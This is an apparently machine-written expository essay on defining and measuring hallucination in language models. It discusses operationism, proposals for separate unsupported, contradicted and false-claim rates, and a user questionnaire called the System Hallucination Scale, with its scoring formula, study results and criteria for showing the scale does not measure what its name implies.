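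Taken literally, however, Bridgman's doctrine makes construct validity meaningless. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that a method that defines a concept is automatically a valid measure of it. The ROUGE rule would then be right about "elevation" by definition. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that every new method would create a new concept, leaving science with an endless list of concepts and no simple theory to connect them. The psychologist B. F. Skinner also thought that the claim that a concept is synonymous with its operations "cannot be taken literally" (*Cumulative Record*, chapter 28, B. F. Skinner Foundation).

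Two measures can also agree without measuring the same thing. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. Similarly, the two 30% rates for the ten-claim answer discussed earlier came from different sets of claims.

A more modest version of the doctrine survives these objections. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that psychologists who offered operational definitions were giving only partial and temporary specifications of how they used a concept. An evaluator can likewise fix what "hallucination" means for one test without claiming that the word means nothing else. People can then use their broader understanding of the word to criticise the test.

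The potter Josiah Wedgwood's temperature scale shows how such criticism works. In the eighteenth century, he measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and when he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, one furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The procedure was explicit, but the chemist John Frederic Daniell could see that the results were wrong because they put the melting point of silver far above red heat. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that they melt soon after they glow bright red.

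Hempel's argument is also perhaps the best case for leaving the general term "hallucination" loosely defined. He thought scientists should develop concepts and theories together, revising their measurements as they learn more. If the whole field adopted one definition today, it might group errors that later turn out to have different causes. That is a reason not to settle the meaning permanently, but evaluators still need to say what a particular test counted.

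### One definition or several named measures

Results may be no easier to compare if every paper states its own definition. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted 31 ways of defining hallucination among papers that defined it. Stated definitions at least let readers see when two rates are not comparable, though comparable rates would be more useful.

Liu and colleagues consider the word "hallucination" too well established to ban, and hope that their common template will make the differences between tests visible. But two teams that fill it in differently will still both report a "hallucination rate", and someone who reads only the headline will not see the difference.

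Kim and colleagues prefer one strict definition, with confabulations, semantic illusions and expressed uncertainty reported separately. The separate names make it clear that these are different things. But the scheme requires a correct answer to each question, so the imagined developer could not use it to decide how to treat a true addition to a summary. Researchers who use these names would also still need to describe their procedure, since adding one instruction to the set of prompts greatly reduced the share of confabulations.

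The summariser's developer could report an unsupported-claim rate and a contradicted-claim rate from the same labels, and add a false-claim rate if the annotators also checked the facts. Another team could then compare whichever rates it had measured in the same way. This requires researchers to agree on a few narrow measures, which should be easier than agreeing on what hallucination is. The false-claim rate takes longer to measure, because annotators have to check claims against the world and not just against one article.

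### Errors that readers cannot recognise

Counting false claims does not show whether readers notice them. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, try to measure the reader's side with a questionnaire. It covers five dimensions: factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction. Each has one favourable and one unfavourable statement, which users rate from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). If *p* is the rating of the favourable statement and *n* the rating of the unfavourable one, then

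dimension score = (*p* − *n*) / 4

If a user agrees that the response was factually reliable (1) and strongly disagrees that the model often made things up (−2), the score for factual accuracy is 0.75. The overall score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the average of the scores for the five dimensions.

In the study, 193 people each tried two of five chatbots. They asked questions whose answers they could check, as well as trick questions, for example about people who do not exist. On a scale where a higher score means a less deceptive chatbot, the average was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for presentation. Users agreed in 43.8% of the ratings that the model had presented false information in a confident and misleading way, but in only 22.8% that it had frequently produced false information. The difficulty of recognising errors seems to have been a bigger problem for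 these users than the number of errors.

Müller and colleagues state explicitly that the scale measures *perceived reliability*. Nobody checked whether the responses were true, and users cannot report errors they miss, so a model that misled everyone could get an excellent score. They defend the name by pointing out that the widely used System Usability Scale also measures only what users perceive. The comparison is not very convincing, because a user's impression is part of what makes software usable, whereas a false statement is false whether or not anyone notices. Some items are also awkward. For example, a user who saw no false information would have no good way to rate the statement that false information "was easy to recognize".

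They do, however, say in advance what would prove them wrong. They plan to compare users' scores with experts' checks of the same conversations, and they expect the scores to have a correlation of at least 0.40 with the share of facts that are correct. If the correlation is below 0.20, they write, the scale does not measure what its name implies, and they should rename or restructure it. That threshold is lenient, since a correlation of 0.20 means factual accuracy accounts for only 4% of the variation in users' scores.
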